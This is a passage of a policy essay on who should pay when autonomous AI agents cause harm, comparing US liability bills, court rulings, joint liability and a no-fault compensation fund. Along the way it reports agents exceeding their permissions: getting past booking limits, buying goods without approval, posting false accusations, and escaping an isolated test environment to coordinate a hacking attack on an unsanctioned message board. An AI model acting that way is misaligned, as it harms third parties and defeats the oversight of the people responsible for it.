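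Congress has given platforms some narrower duties, such as the Take It Down Act's requirement that covered platforms remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. A similar rule for bots could make a platform liable only for harm that occurred after it ignored a credible complaint. This would be fairer than making the platform liable for everything a bot does, which would give it a reason to ban useful bots too. But platforms might still remove lawful posts to avoid liability, and the rule wouldn't cover harm that occurred before anyone complained.

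### What the bills in Congress would change

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. The bill would amend the main US hacking law, which is hard to apply when no human intended a break-in. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) explains that the bill has separate tests for operators and developers. Operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

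Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) instead describes the plan as making AI firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk one knows about, while a "should have known" test also covers carelessness, so developers would face the stricter standard if 葉's account is right.

Andrew, the Australian whose agent got past his gym's booking limits, could have been liable for at most the waitlist request under either version of the operator test, because he made that request after learning what the agent could do. The developer of a leading model could hardly deny knowing that the model could hack, since the large AI companies test for this before release. The dispute would be over whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

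The bill covers only hacking, so it would not have helped Shambaugh. It is also unclear from press coverage whether the bill has been introduced. Graham's (2026) *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* reported that the senators had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* described only plans to do so.

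Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reported that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would therefore not have to prove what a company did wrong when it trained a model, which is often the hardest part of their case. The objection is that the company would also pay for accidents it could not have prevented at a reasonable cost, and would probably pass the expense of those accidents on to careful customers.

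The AI LEAD Act, the 2025 bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin, is more detailed. U.S. Senate records list it as S. 2937. The bill's text, before the US Senate, gives claimants four grounds for suing a developer:

- The developer designed the product carelessly. The claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
- The developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen.
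- The product did not live up to an express promise.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the developer took all possible care. This covers misuse that was reasonably foreseeable.

The bill covers financial loss and damage to reputation as well as injury, so Shambaugh could have used it to sue the developer of the model that wrote the post, though he would have had to find out which of several models that was.

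Under the AI LEAD Act, operators would be liable if they substantially modified the product, or if they intentionally misused it and the misuse caused the harm. An operator who did neither, such as one who was merely careless, could have the federal claim dismissed if the developer was in court and able to pay. Otherwise, the operator could be held liable in the developer's place. Victims could also sue a careless operator for negligence under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict.

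A substantial modification must be a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and it must alter the product's purpose, function or use. The operator's liability therefore depends partly on how much the developer allowed. OpenClaw is designed to let people write a personality file, so even a belligerent one might not count as a substantial modification. The same instructions might count if someone forced them into a product that the developer had locked.

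A broader Republican draft bill, Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That duty is closer to ordinary negligence law and would cover the careless operators whom the AI LEAD Act leaves out. In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, Manatt considered the draft unlikely to advance in its original form.

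None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing legislation on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

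### The argument that existing law is enough

The Trump administration wants AI companies to pay for harm but doesn't think this requires new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump has suggested that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of control. On 9 October his AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but it specified no penalty.

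Courts have started to adapt existing law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The court accepted that the app could be a product and that the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Law professor Paul Ohm told senators that judge-made law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations.

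Even so, Ohm recommended letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack, and making both strictly liable for serious injury or death connected with one. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. The Institute for Law & AI had earlier warned senators that existing law might penalise the wrong people and leave victims uncompensated, and that courts could be slow to respond because they decide one case at a time.

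The administration's position also leaves unclear how responsibility should be divided. Its March 2026 legislative framework opposed holding developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, according to The Fulcrum. That fits with making developers pay for rogue agents only if courts can tell misuse from a defect. But the same incident can be described as both, as when an operator removes an agent's limits and the agent then does something the operator never wanted.

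### When the developer is also the operator

OpenAI made the models, set up the test and ran the agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so the case did not raise the problem of dividing responsibility between developer and operator. The agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 carried out the attack. These figures come from METR, an independent evaluator.

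California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI can dispute either claim, but it can't blame a customer's settings. It also has the logs and can afford to pay damages.

Suppose instead that 700 hobbyists had each run one of the agents. Hugging Face would have had to find them and work out what each agent contributed. The hobbyists would have blamed OpenAI's model, and OpenAI would have blamed their instructions.

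### Three agents that do the same damage

The different rules are easier to compare if the harm stays the same. Suppose an agent on an ordinary errand breaks into a small firm's booking system and destroys records, which costs the firm $50,000. Nobody asked it to break in. The three versions of the case differ in who set up the agent and whether the firm can find that person:

- Ana subscribes to a company's hosted agent and leaves the default settings alone.
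- Ben uses the same service but gets around its approval step and tells the agent to ignore its restrictions. He has $10,000.
- An unknown person runs an open-weight model from a solvent American company on a home computer, after stripping out its safety training.

| Rule | Ana's default agent | Ben's agent without limits | Untraceable open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer, if it was careless | Ben, up to $10,000, plus the developer if it was careless too | Nobody, unless the developer was careless |
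| Hawley–Murphy | The developer, if its safeguards fell short | Ben if he was reckless, and the developer if its safeguards fell short | The developer, if its safeguards fell short |
| Strict developer liability, as in the CLAIM draft | The developer | The developer, unless the law excuses it for Ben's changes | The developer, unless the law exempts modified models |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, if the product was defective or it was otherwise at fault | Ben if he substantially modified or misused the agent, and the developer for its own part | The developer, if it was at fault or a defect contributed |
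| Operator-only strict liability | Ana | Ben, up to $10,000 | Nobody |

Ana has the strongest case for not having to pay, because she made almost no choices and couldn't have inspected the model. A reporter whose OpenAI Operator agent bought eggs without permission was in a similar position. Haykel, in a report for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), points out that the same safeguard failure might have allowed much larger mistakes. Only the developer could have fixed that failure for everyone.

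Ben's case is nearly the reverse. Making the developer pay for everything would let him keep the advantages of an agent without limits while other customers bore the cost. But the developer may deserve a share of the responsibility if anyone could remove the approval step by typing one sentence, because that was a design choice too.

In the third case, either a developer that had no contact with the person responsible or a victim who did nothing wrong has to bear the loss. Operator-only liability leaves it with the victim, even though it appears to make someone else pay.

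### Would developer liability weaken care or restrict open models?

Operators who know that a developer will always pay have less reason to be careful. In the earlier example, $600 of care prevents $1,500 in expected harm. An operator who is sure to pay half the damages would still take care, but one who pays only 30 percent would not.

Courts can reduce this problem by giving careless operators a larger share of the responsibility than careful ones. Developers can also respond by making approval steps harder to remove, or by charging more for agents that can act without approval. These changes may work better for customers like Ana than any threat of damages, because they don't have to learn which settings are safe. But companies would then decide what their customers may do with an agent, and a company afraid of lawsuits might remove useful features.

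Open-weight models are a harder problem because developers can't monitor, update or switch off the copies people have downloaded. Anyone with the right skills can remove the safety training, a process that 葉 describes as model ablation. If developers had to pay for all the harm done with every copy, they could not estimate the total or charge users for it. Many would keep their weights private, which would leave operators more dependent on a few large companies.

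More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to do the opposite. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run models themselves and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Reason (2025) argued more generally that the AI LEAD Act would set American AI back.

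Open-weight developers know that some users will remove the safeguards, which is still a good reason not to exempt them entirely. The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for free software, and it counts anyone who designs or codes an AI system for other people's use as a developer. That could include volunteers who work on programs like OpenClaw. Removing the safety training may not count as a substantial modification if the developer reasonably anticipates that users will do it. As the practice becomes better known, it may become harder to shift liability to the person who removes the training, unless a court finds that they intentionally misused the model.

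A more workable rule would base liability on what the release added to the danger. A developer might be liable if it published weights with exceptional hacking skills that were not otherwise available and had ignored a known way to reduce those skills. It would not be liable merely because its model was one of many that could have done the job. This gives developers some reason to be careful without making them liable for all the harm people do with their models on home computers. But the firm in the third case would get nothing from the developer if the developer acted reasonably, and the rule would have little effect on developers outside the reach of American courts, including some that make the best open-weight models.

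### Joint liability and the right to recover

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full damages from any one responsible party, which can then recover the others' shares from them. Suppose a court finds Ben 80 percent responsible for the firm's $50,000 loss and the developer 20 percent. If each owed only their own share, the firm would get $10,000 from the developer and at most the $10,000 Ben has. Under joint and several liability, the firm could collect all $50,000 from the developer, which would have a claim against Ben for $40,000. The developer would probably recover no more than $10,000 of that, so it would bear the shortfall instead of the firm.

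With the right to recover, the company behind a hosted agent also takes on the job of finding the operator, and it already has customer records. Companies that expected to need these records would have a reason to check customers' identities before letting them run risky agents, and perhaps to ask for a deposit. They would become gatekeepers without a separate law requiring it, but they would also collect more data about people who never harm anyone.

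It may seem unfair for a company that is 20 percent responsible to pay 80 percent of the loss. Many American states have limited the rule for this reason. Texas, for example, generally requires a defendant to pay the whole amount only if it was more than 50 percent responsible. The Texas rule would leave the firm in the case of Ben's agent with most of its loss. One compromise would divide an absent or penniless operator's share between the developer and any platform or host that was also at fault, in proportion to their responsibility, but this wouldn't help a developer that was the only other party at fault.

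A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, would allow joint and several liability for developers, distributors and deployers, with shares based on what each contributed. It would also void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability to someone else. Otherwise a developer could use its terms of service to reclaim the whole amount from a customer who had done little wrong.

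The AI LEAD Act has a similar ban on unreasonable contract terms, but its rule on joint fault is confusing. It would make the developer and deployer jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole harm. If a court applied the limit literally, the firm could collect only the developer's portion and would have to bear Ben's missing share itself. The bill lets victims collect an absent developer's share from the operator, but has no matching rule for an absent operator.

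Joint liability works only if at least one solvent party is legally responsible. If the developer of the open-weight model did nothing wrong and its model was not defective, no one shares liability with the missing operator.

### Paying victims from a fund

A no-fault fund can pay in that case because the victim doesn't have to prove who was careless. Britain has long had one for road accidents, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured drivers and untraced hit-and-run drivers. Motor insurers fund it through a levy and pass the cost on to insured drivers. The American vaccine injury programme uses a tax on each dose instead, and people must generally apply to it before suing a manufacturer.

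A fund to compensate people harmed by agents could collect a small levy from the companies that host them. If a million hosted agents each contributed $5 a year, the fund could pay 100 claims of $50,000 each year, before administrative costs. The levy would be hard to charge on open-weight models running at home, so paying customers would subsidise the victims of free software. The levy could also be spread across cloud companies and platforms that admit bots, but it still would not target the people causing the harm.

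To encourage care, the fund should charge more for products with a bad record and have the right to recover its payments from any operator or developer at fault. In Ben's case, it could pay the firm before Ben and the developer had settled who was to blame, then recover what it could from Ben and pursue the developer for a weak approval step.

False claims would be a bigger problem for a fund covering agents than for one covering cars. A collision usually leaves damage and injuries, while someone who deleted their own records could blame an unknown agent. The Motor Insurers' Bureau restricts claims for property damaged by untraced vehicles, partly because such claims are easy to invent. A fund for agents would need evidence such as server logs or an agent identifier, but the agents that are hardest to trace would often leave the least evidence.

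For these reasons a fund would suit injuries and well-documented financial losses better than attacks on someone's reputation. To compensate Shambaugh, it would have had to decide whether MJ Rathbun's accusations were false, how many people believed them and how much to pay him for the harm. A court would face the same questions, but it would also hear from the person accused of causing the harm, if anyone could find them.
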